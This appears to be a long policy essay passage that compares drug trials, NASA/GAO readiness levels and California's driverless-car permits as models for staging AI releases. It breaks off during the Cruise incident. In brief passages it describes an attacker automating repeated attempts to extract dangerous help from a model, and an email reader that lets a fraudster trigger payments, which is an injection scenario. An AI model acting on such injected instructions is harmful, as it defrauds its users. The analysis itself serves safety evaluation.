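
In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that German doctors were already giving to pregnant women for morning sickness (WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026)). At the time, the law let a company start selling a drug if the FDA didn't act within 60 days. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was more anecdotal than clinical and refused to approve the drug (FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*). She also wanted data showing it was safe in pregnancy.

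In November 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, warned that thalidomide was causing babies to be born with shortened or missing limbs. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts that more than 10,000 babies worldwide had such defects. Kelsey had insisted on a standard of evidence without predicting this harm, and the 14 months that passed were long enough for it to show up in other countries. If every country had waited, the harm might not have shown up in that time.

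The FDA's approval process also had a gap. While its application was pending, Richardson-Merrell could distribute the drug for what it called clinical trials without the FDA's permission. It gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 babies were born with deformities. People who want gates on the internal use of AI models worry about the same gap.

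In October 1962, Congress required companies to send the FDA their plans before testing a drug on people, get the volunteers' informed consent, and prove in well-controlled studies that the drug worked. Companies also had to wait for the agency's explicit approval before selling it. The number of new drugs approved each year fell from an average of 46 to about 16 over the next decade, and critics cited the drop as an argument against the law.

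### Promising until phase 3

Phase 3 exists because good early results often don't last. *FDA's Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* covers 22 products that had looked promising in phase 2. In phase 3, fourteen didn't work as hoped, one was unsafe, and seven failed on both counts. The FDA picked these cases because they had failed, so they don't show how common such failures are.

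One prominent failure was torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol. People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks, so the drug seemed likely to prevent them. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, tested it on 15,067 patients. HDL rose by about 72%, and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, fell. But in December 2006 the trial's safety board counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with a standard cholesterol drug and 51 among those taking the standard drug alone. Pfizer stopped the trial at once. Earlier that week, a Pfizer executive had told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval, according to Patient Care.

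### The CAST trial

HDL was a surrogate, an easily measured result that stands in for the outcome that matters. The best-known case of a surrogate improving while the outcome worsened is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them very well. The FDA had approved both for life-threatening rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. By 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking them (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

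Nobody had shown that patients lived longer on drugs that controlled extra heartbeats. A pilot study of 500 people found that the drugs could control the extra beats but was too small to show whether they affected deaths (Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*). The US government therefore paid for a full trial, which began in June 1987. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms.

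NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes a trial in which every patient first tried the drugs openly. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% continued, so a drug had already "worked" by that measure for everyone in the next stage. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which.

After an average of ten months, the deaths were as follows.

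| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% among patients on the drugs and 3.5% among those on a placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The safety board saw the pattern in April 1989, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, until 1991, when they stopped that too because of excess deaths.

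The extra beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, and drugs that suppress them can set off worse rhythms. The final report on the two drugs left the mechanism open. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, criticizes doctors for applying the result to kinds of heart disease that CAST never studied. Surrogates aren't always misleading. NIH notes that many drugs that lower blood pressure also reduce strokes. But a good surrogate and a bad one can look the same until someone runs a trial like CAST.

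CAST also exposed a limit of FDA approval. American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA hasn't approved, and many gave these drugs to patients without symptoms, so common use became broader than the use the FDA had approved.

### What 3,000 patients can't show

Even an honest phase 3 trial that measures the right outcome will miss some harms. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If five million people then take the drug, as many as 5,000 could have liver failure. In a typical trial with 3,000 patients in total, only about half get the drug, which raises the limit to one in 500.

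Now suppose the true rate is one in 10,000. The chance that 3,000 patients taking the drug include no case at all is

(1 − 0.0001)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

so the trial will probably look clean, though five million users would have about 500 cases. A trial would need about 30,000 people on the drug to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

Common illnesses pose a different problem, because some patients would have had them anyway. Suppose a trial has two groups of 1,500 people, and 1% of each would normally have a heart attack during it. If the drug raises that risk by half, about 22 people who take it would have heart attacks, compared with 15 in the other group. Chance alone produces a gap that big roughly one time in five, so the researchers would have little reason to blame the drug.

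### Vioxx

Something like this happened with Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck. When the FDA approved it in May 1999, the safety data covered about 5,000 patients who had taken it and showed no increase in heart attacks.

Merck then ran a trial, VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The results came out in November 2000. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. That was possible, but VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether this explained the difference. The FDA added information about the heart risk to the label in April 2002, but the drug stayed on sale.

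In a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. The difference was about 0.7 events per 100 patients per year, which is hard to detect in a small study but means over 7,000 extra events for every million people who take the drug for a year. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, by which time some 20 million Americans had taken it.

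Risks can be missed because of incomplete reporting as well as statistical limits. The published VIGOR paper left out three heart attacks among patients on Vioxx because they happened after a cut-off date, which was earlier for heart problems than for stomach problems. In 2005 the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that at least two of its authors had known about the three heart attacks before they revised the paper. Merck replied that it had followed the cut-off it set in advance. The FDA had the full figures by early 2001, so for a time it knew more than doctors who relied on the journal.

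### Missing trials and switched outcomes

A company can mislead doctors without inventing any data. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what had been published in journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were reported as the FDA saw them. A doctor reading the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA's files put the figure at 51%.

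Outcome switching is subtler. Researchers say beforehand what they will measure, find no benefit, and then report something else that happened to improve. In GlaxoSmithKline's Study 329, which tested the antidepressant Paxil on teenagers, the drug did no better than a placebo on any of the eight outcomes in the original plan. The researchers tested at least 19 more, and Paxil beat the placebo on four. The 2001 paper called the drug generally well tolerated and effective.

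It's easy to see how this can happen with a useless drug. If each outcome has a 5% chance of looking positive by luck and there are 27 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks positive is

1 − 0.95^27 ≈ 0.75

The true figure would be somewhat lower because outcomes in a real trial overlap. For example, a patient who sleeps better may also feel less sad.

Journals and US law now require researchers to register many trials in advance, but registration only helps if someone checks the published results against the plan. In 2015 and 2016 a team led by the doctor Ben Goldacre compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered plans or protocols. Nine had reported everything properly, and the rest had dropped planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. In July 2025 the FDA made some of its own evidence easier to check by publishing more than 200 past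 rejection letters.

### Approval first, proof later

In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a follow-up trial. This worked well for HIV because drugs that lowered the amount of virus in the blood also kept people alive.

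Withdrawing a drug can take years after its follow-up trial fails, as it did with Makena. The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 to prevent premature birth. In a trial of 463 women, 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on a placebo. The FDA treated the reduction in early births as a surrogate for healthier babies. A follow-up trial of 1,708 women, with results in 2019, found that about 11% of each group gave birth before 35 weeks and that babies in the Makena group were no healthier. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company fought the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

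Early approval had made the follow-up trial harder to run. American women who could get the drug from their doctors had little reason to risk getting a placebo, so most participants came from other countries. The company then argued that these women were at lower risk and that the result might not apply to Americans.

Biogen never completed a follow-up trial of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. It stopped two phase 3 trials in March 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. It then analysed more of the data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit. In November 2020, none of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted to accept the better trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains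 of people with Alzheimer's, and three of the advisers resigned.

About a third of patients on the high dose of Aduhelm had brain swelling that showed up on scans, usually without symptoms. Biogen had until 2030 to finish the follow-up trial, but in January 2024 it dropped the drug and ended the trial early, so nobody knows whether Aduhelm helped the people who took it. Another drug that removes amyloid, lecanemab, has since slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, so lower amyloid may be a useful surrogate for slower decline.

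Other follow-up trials also ran late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had missed a planned completion date. That December, Congress let the FDA require a follow-up trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report progress every six months, and the FDA can withdraw a drug faster when a trial fails. Under draft guidance from January 2025, "under way" should generally mean that the trial has started enrolling patients.

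Other recent changes loosen the rules. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut its review of some drugs from about a year to one or two months. In its guide for companies, the agency asks for adequate data from two large, controlled trials, but in February 2026 its leaders wrote that one trial plus supporting evidence would be the new default. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two, so a lot now depends on how good the supporting evidence is.

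### Fraud, gaming and honest error

Those of these failures that involved dishonesty need different remedies from the rest. An Alabama doctor went to prison for fabricating data in a large safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek, which the FDA approved in 2004. Inspectors can catch such fraud by comparing a trial's records with the patients' own files. Prosecutors have also punished companies for how they sold drugs. GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to charges that included promoting Paxil for children, and Merck pleaded guilty in 2011 to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

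Much of the rest was legal, or at least nobody went to court over it. A company could leave a trial with bad results unpublished, choose a convenient cut-off date, or delay a follow-up. Inspectors looking for fake patients won't catch these practices. It helps to fix outcomes and dates in advance, publish every result, and make approval lapse if the follow-up doesn't arrive. The 2022 law partly addresses the problem, but accelerated approvals still don't expire automatically.

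CAST is usually described as an honest error, in which doctors had a reasonable theory that was wrong, but some scholars disagree. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's view that drug companies' money had a lot to do with why the theory was so widely believed. Both accounts could be true, and in either case checking the pilot study for fraud wouldn't have saved anyone, because the drugs did suppress the extra beats and only a trial that counted deaths could show the problem.

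### What carries over to AI

Letting exposure grow with the evidence carries over well to AI. A developer could release a model to 1,000 users, then 100,000, and write down beforehand what it needs to learn at each stage. Staged access for AI has so far depended more on which users the developer trusts. That is useful, but it is a trial only if someone has said what result would stop the next stage.

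CAST also shows why test scores can mislead. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is easy to count, as extra heartbeats were, but it doesn't measure how much harm people do with the model. For some products, a developer could measure that harm directly. The vendor of the payment assistant could randomly pick half of a group of willing customers, let the assistant send their payments, keep the clerk's check for the other half, and compare the two halves' fraud losses. An independent board could monitor the losses and stop the trial if necessary. Nobody can run such an experiment for a biological attack, so developers have to rely on surrogates for that risk.

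The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is that patients take the same molecule that volunteers took in the trial, while developers and their customers keep changing the models. To deal with such changes in medical devices that contain AI, the FDA now lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan that says which changes it will make and how it will test them. That is a good idea for a device with one job, but such a plan is much harder to write for a general-purpose model. The AI Now Institute thinks regulators who want to evaluate finished applications will at least need clear documentation of the underlying models, including their training data.

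Unlike drugs, models also face users who try to make them fail. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, each new patient faces that same risk. But if a model gives dangerous help once in 10,000 random attempts, an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting it, and can then tell others what worked. The rule of three gives a reasonable upper limit on the risk from ordinary use but can badly understate the risk from someone who is looking for the failure.

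In other ways AI is easier to test and withdraw than a drug. Testers can run thousands of trials on a model in a day and repeat any of them on an identical copy, whereas clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). A developer can also switch off a model it hosts, while Merck had to ask millions of people to stop taking pills they had at home.

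## What technology readiness levels certify

Engineers use technology readiness levels to record how much evidence there is that a new technology works. This purpose is narrower than a drug regulator's, which is to find out whether a medicine does more good than harm.

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the first version of the scale in 1974. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* explains that it had seven levels, which nobody formally defined until 1989, and that the agency adopted a nine-level version in the 1990s. John Mankins, who worked in NASA's advanced concepts office, then described all nine in a short white paper with examples and rough costs.

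### One solar panel, nine levels

Suppose a laboratory discovers a material that could make better solar panels for spacecraft. The table applies the definitions in *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) to this case. The level 5 test is Mankins's own example.

| Level | What engineers must show | Evidence for the solar panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle | Measurements of how the material turns light into electricity |
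| 2 | A possible use | A proposal to put it on spacecraft, still without experimental proof |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Laboratory samples that perform as the calculations predicted |
| 4 | Parts that work together in a laboratory | A few cells, wired up on a bench, that produce enough power |
| 5 | Parts that work in a relevant environment | A section of panel, with supports and power supplies, that works in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
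| 6 | A prototype that works in a relevant environment | A working model of the whole power system that passes realistic tests |
| 7 | A prototype that works in space | A panel at or near full size that works in orbit |
| 8 | A finished system that passes its tests | The actual panel, qualified for flight |
| 9 | Success in real missions | A spacecraft that has run on the panel |

A "relevant environment" reproduces the conditions most likely to make the technology fail. For the solar panel, a vacuum chamber on the ground may be enough. Mankins also describes a radiator that sheds heat through droplets of liquid. Weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together determine whether it works, so engineers have to test it in space even to reach level 6.

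Mankins estimates that levels 4 and 5 each cost several times as much as the level before, and level 8 is usually the most expensive. Moving up the levels also takes time. A NASA manager called it "almost meteoric" when NASA's chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make some jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years.

### How the Pentagon turned the scale into a gate

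Because the later steps cost so much, it makes sense to check the evidence before paying for them. In the US Defense Department, the main check comes at Milestone B, when officials decide whether a major weapon programme may begin full development. For years, a programme could not legally pass until the responsible official certified, after an independent review, that its technology had worked in a relevant environment (roughly level 6).

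The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, prefers level 7. Its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) accepts level 6 in special cases such as spacecraft, where testing in the real environment would be impractical.

Under the old law, an official could waive the certification for critical national security reasons. The programme's budget documents then had to state prominently that it hadn't met the requirements, so Congress could see which programmes had skipped the step. In December 2024 Congress deleted both the waiver and the labelling rule, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*. It also changed the section's title from "certification required" to "factors to be considered". The official must now confirm that certain factors "were considered", including a demonstration in a relevant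 environment. On a plain reading, an official could consider the evidence, find it weak and approve the programme anyway.

Some programmes never face this gate because the department has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and equipment that it hopes to finish within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. Nine that started with several immature technologies had made limited progress on them. GAO recommended that programmes on this route either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed.

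### Does skipping the step cause overruns?

GAO's best-known evidence is a comparison of four products that it first published in 1999.

| Product | Level of its new technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armor submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

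A pattern across four products can't establish that immature technology caused the overruns. GAO notes that Comanche's scope, funding and pace changed for other reasons. The two products that stayed on plan were a satellite and a car with one or two new technologies each, while the two that didn't were weapons with five each. Even if maturity made no difference, both overruns would fall on the two immature products by chance one time in six.

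Even so, immaturity probably causes some of the trouble. If a new sensor turns out to need twice the expected power, engineers have to redesign the parts around it, which costs far more once those parts exist. But GAO's comparison can't show how large the effect is.

The Army's Future Combat Systems, which was to combine 14 weapon systems with an advanced information network, had the same mixture of problems on a much larger scale. By March 2008, the Army had used half the development schedule and budget, or five years and $12 billion, and 42 of the 44 critical technologies were still immature. GAO attributes the programme's cancellation in 2011 to major technical challenges, as well as its cost, the Army's acquisition strategy and poor oversight.

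### The submarine with a short list

A readiness review begins with a list of critical technologies, which are the new or newly adapted ones that the system depends on. Anything left off the list gets no rating, so a programme can look mature because nobody has examined its hardest parts.

In 2015 the Navy reviewed the technology for the Columbia class, the submarines that will replace the ones now carrying American nuclear missiles. The review was part of a plan to build 12 boats for $126 billion. GAO checked it two years later and found that the Navy had left several technologies off its list of critical technologies. The power system, the nuclear reactor, the missile compartment and the propulsor that drives the boat were all essential to the submarine's performance and still needed development and testing.

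GAO said the review understated the technical risk, but it didn't accuse the Navy of faking a test. As a result of the understatement, Congress may not have known the full risk as it committed more and more money. A gate that checked only the technologies on the Navy's list would have missed the problem.

Familiarity with a technology can lead to the same mistake. In 2002 GAO found that the Army had overestimated the maturity of Crusader, a new artillery system. The Army had not identified all the critical technologies, partly because it had long experience with some of them. But a part that works well in one vehicle may fail in another that shakes more or runs hotter.

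### Other ways to get a flattering rating

The people who know a technology best often have the most to gain from a high rating. A programme manager may need to promise impressive performance to get funding, and a contractor may be too optimistic while competing for a contract. GAO therefore wants independent experts to rate the technology before major decisions, with signed statements of independence and a written record of any disagreement. But the programme manager usually recruits those experts, which gives the manager some influence over the result.

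The wording of the levels also allows optimistic ratings, because organisations disagree about what counts as a "relevant" or "operational" environment. For example, a drone that finds vehicles by camera might pass its tests in a sunny desert. Its maker could claim a higher rating by calling the desert relevant because the army operates there, while a sceptic could reject that rating because a relevant environment should include fog and camouflage.

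More testing can lower a technology's readiness rating. The Defense and Commerce departments committed to building a new generation of weather satellites when only one of 14 critical technologies was mature. After more testing, the contractor found that one technology was less mature than people had thought.

Averaging readiness levels would hide an immature technology. If nine technologies are at level 8 and one is at level 3, the average is 7.5, but the system can't work without the one at level 3. GAO gives a group of technologies the rating of its least mature member.

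Even this rule doesn't deal with parts that work separately and fail together. Suppose a system has ten parts, each connected to all the others. That makes 45 connections. If every part is perfect and each connection independently has a 99% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is

0.99^45 ≈ 0.64

so about a third of such systems would have at least one fault. In 2006 researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a separate scale for connections, along with a way to combine it with the readiness levels into a score for the whole system. Several development programmes have used the method, but it has a much shorter record than the original scale.

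The payment assistant could have a fault of this kind. Its email reader may reliably follow instructions from the customer's staff, and its banking software may reliably carry out any payment order it receives. When the vendor connects them, an email from a fraudster can trigger a transfer.

### Mature technology can be dangerous

A landmine that armies have used for decades is at technology readiness level 9 because it has worked as its makers intended. The scale doesn't measure whom it hurts. GAO's guide says a readiness review doesn't assign a project a level of risk, though it can identify gaps in the evidence that a separate risk assessment should examine.

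Even level 9 doesn't guarantee that a technology is reliable. Mankins estimated that reaching it costs roughly as much as a launch and 30 days of operations, so a single mission may be enough. If that one mission succeeds, the failure rate could still be as high as 95%, by the calculation behind the rule of three (1 − *p* = 0.05). GAO asks for enough repeated tests to reach statistical significance, but the definition of level 9 doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

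The Space Shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. By the rule of three, 24 successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as one in eight. The true rate was probably much lower, since the fleet lost two of its 135 flights. The Shuttle was "flight proven" throughout, even though that loss rate is terrible by the standards of passenger aircraft.

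Greater maturity can make an AI model more dangerous, because a model that moves up the readiness scale may also cross a capability threshold. Under a rule that allowed release at level 9, the model's growing usefulness to attackers would then count in favor of releasing it.

### Levels for machine learning

Mankins applied the scale to AI in 1995, when he gave the use of a new AI tool in NASA's mission control as an example of level 9. But the scale, like drug trials, fits AI awkwardly because developers keep changing their models. NASA would put a major improvement to a proven fuel cell back at level 1, while Mankins says only that an upgrade should restart at "the appropriate level". For a retrained model, nobody may know which level that is, because retraining can change behaviour the developer didn't mean to change. Experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending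 on the technology, and a frontier developer may have a new model by then.

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) rewrote the scale for products that learn from data. The new scale starts at level 0, where researchers may have only an idea and some mathematics. Each level ends with a review, and teams record what they tested and assumed on a "TRL Card" that goes with the project to the next team.

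At level 1 the reviewers are all researchers, and engineers join them at level 3. At level 4 the team has to demonstrate the system on real data and discuss whom it might harm. By level 6 the team must check how well the model performs when the data in use differ from its training data. A project can return to a lower level if a review shows that it needs more research. As in GAO's guide, the lowest-rated part sets the rating for the whole system, so a payment assistant with a level 8 invoice reader and a level 4 fraud detector would be at level 4.

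These are sensible additions, especially the attention to data, which the original scale leaves out. Lavin and colleagues call their approach "proven" and illustrate it with projects in medical diagnosis, satellite imagery and particle physics. These examples show that teams can use the levels, but not that teams who use them release fewer faulty products. The levels also assume that a product has target uses by level 6, but a general-purpose model may have thousands.

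### A military version

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, start from the problem that an AI system could reach level 7 and still fail when it meets something unlike its training data. They propose that a military AI system should also have to meet a minimum standard on five criteria:

- **Alignment:** it acts within its commanders' intentions and the rules of engagement.
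- **Justified confidence:** test results under varied and stressful conditions support trusting it.
- **Governance:** someone is accountable for it, monitors it and can shut it off.
- **Data readiness:** its training and test data cover the conditions it will face.
- **Human readiness:** the people using it know its limits and neither obey it blindly nor ignore it.

A drone would fail the data criterion if its vision system had learned only from summer images and it was about to be used in winter. The human criterion covers dangers that tests of the model alone would miss, such as an officer who approves every target the system suggests. Together the five criteria come closer to measuring safety than the original scale, though Browne and Bailey apply them only to narrow military systems and leave general AI aside.

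Browne and Bailey argue that the armed forces could start soon with existing tools, including simulators and red-teaming. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence that systems meeting the five criteria fail less often than others. The hardest standards also still need numbers. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that deciding how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgment, and that governance can turn into box-checking. They would sometimes allow an urgently needed system into use with one criterion only partly met, if commanders knew about the shortfall. The old Milestone B waiver worked much the same way before Congress removed it along with the duty to disclose.

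## How staged permits for driverless cars worked

Unlike a technology readiness level, which describes how far a machine has developed, a driving permit allows the machine to operate, and the state that issued the permit can revoke it. California has required permits to test self-driving cars since 2014 and has offered permits for cars with nobody at the wheel since 2018, so there is a long public record of which problems the permit process detected and which it missed.

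### Three permits and a second regulator

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, who takes over when something goes wrong, another for testing with the driver's seat empty, and a third for deployment to the public.

To run a taxi service, a company with a DMV deployment permit also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers. Under rules the CPUC adopted in 2018 and 2020, a company could give free rides under a pilot permit but needed a CPUC deployment permit to charge fares. Each CPUC permit came in two versions, one for cars with a safety driver and one for cars without, and the company needed the matching DMV permit first.

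The permits also limit where and when the cars may drive. A company's cars might be allowed on city streets but not freeways, or in clear weather but not fog. Some people would set similar limits for AI agents.

### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV rewrote its rules on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now complete 50,000 miles in each of the two testing phases for a light vehicle, or 500,000 for a heavy one. California had previously banned heavy driverless vehicles from its roads. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill against driverless heavy trucks in 2023, and the DMV then began working on rules to allow them (Mishra, Reuters, 2026).

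The company must also submit a safety case. According to the law firm Covington, it must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV will judge its substance, with help from outside experts if necessary. By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has only encouraged companies to submit descriptions of their safety work, and it doesn't approve or comment on them.

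The DMV must be satisfied that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death before it grants a deployment permit. The rules don't define that phrase, so it leaves as much to judgment as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, though here a public agency makes the judgment.

The rules require a modified permit for seven kinds of changes to the product, such as altering the level of automation or the days of operation. A modification can require more test miles and a revised safety case. Covington warns companies to allow time for this when they plan technical changes.

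The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, without taking away the whole permit. Local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and the company must direct the cars to leave within two minutes. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can send the company a notice, which it has 72 hours to answer.

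### What 50,000 miles can prove

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They used the calculation behind the rule of three, with miles in place of trials. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, so the distance needed for 95% confidence is

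3.00 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would increase the miles required. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet.

California asks for 100,000 miles across the two phases, which is 1/2,750 of the RAND figure. A company that drives this distance without a death has shown only that its cars probably kill people at less than 2,750 times the human rate. A car 100 times as deadly as the average human driver would usually pass:

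(1 − 1.09 × 10^−6)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

The true chance of passing is higher still, because a safety driver is there to prevent a crash for half of those miles. Meeting the rule therefore can't prove that a car has a low risk of killing people. For heavy vehicles, the total of a million miles is still far too low.

The miles are better at exposing common faults before the safety driver is removed. If a car gets stuck at a junction once every 5,000 miles, testers will almost certainly see it in 50,000. If they never see it, the rule of three suggests that it happens less than about once in 16,700 miles.

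Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and would need other evidence, such as simulations and pilot studies. They also concluded that regulations would need to change as knowledge grows. California's safety case can include some of that other evidence. But nobody can realistically drive 275 million miles before release, so the best evidence about deaths will come from cars already carrying passengers.

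### Counting takeovers

For years, the best-known figure from California's tests was the number of disengagements. The California DMV defines a disengagement as when the safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or some other concern. Companies with testing permits had to report their disengagements every year, and journalists used the reports to rank them by miles per disengagement.

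In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, in miles per disengagement. Baidu had one disengagement every 18,050 miles and Waymo had one every 13,219. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles in California, with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven about 1.45 million. At Waymo's rate, Baidu would have averaged about eight disengagements over the same distance, and would have had six or fewer by chance nearly 30% of the time.

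A company could also improve its figure without improving its cars. It could test on quiet suburban roads, or do its hardest testing in another state, where California didn't count the disengagements. It had some freedom to decide which takeovers were reportable. It could also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would lower the count but make the tests more dangerous.

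The count also gives the same weight to a takeover when the car hesitates at a green light as to one when it is about to hit a cyclist, so ten of the first kind look worse than one of the second. Like the extra heartbeats in the CAST trial, disengagements were easy to count but didn't measure the harm that mattered.

The measure also stops working once a company removes the safety driver, because nobody is left in the car to take over. The reports cover only driving under testing permits, which came to just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, and leave out driving under deployment permits. The April 2026 rules put more weight on system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, and require companies to report the miles they drive. Companies may find ways to manage these figures too, but a stuck car is harder to hide because other people can see it blocking the road.

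### Uber goes to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. It argued that it didn't need one because a person sat at the wheel and watched the car. Twenty other companies had obtained the permit, which cost $150. A week later California's DMV cancelled the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, and Uber took them to Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them and criticized California for holding back innovation.

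On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car while Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

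The investigators blamed the safety driver's inattention, and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

The Herzberg case is good evidence that a company will cross a state line to avoid even a cheap permit, but much weaker evidence that California's permit would have prevented her death. Uber had gone back and obtained a California permit in March 2017 and still held it when the crash happened. The permit required training for safety drivers and reports on crashes and disengagements, but it didn't require a second person in the car or a review of how the software handled pedestrians.

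### Cruise

By August 2023 Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM), had passed every stage of California's permit process. On 10 August the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected, and the fire chief said driverless cars had interfered with firefighters at least 55 times that year. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

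On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, say the dragging probably injured her further.

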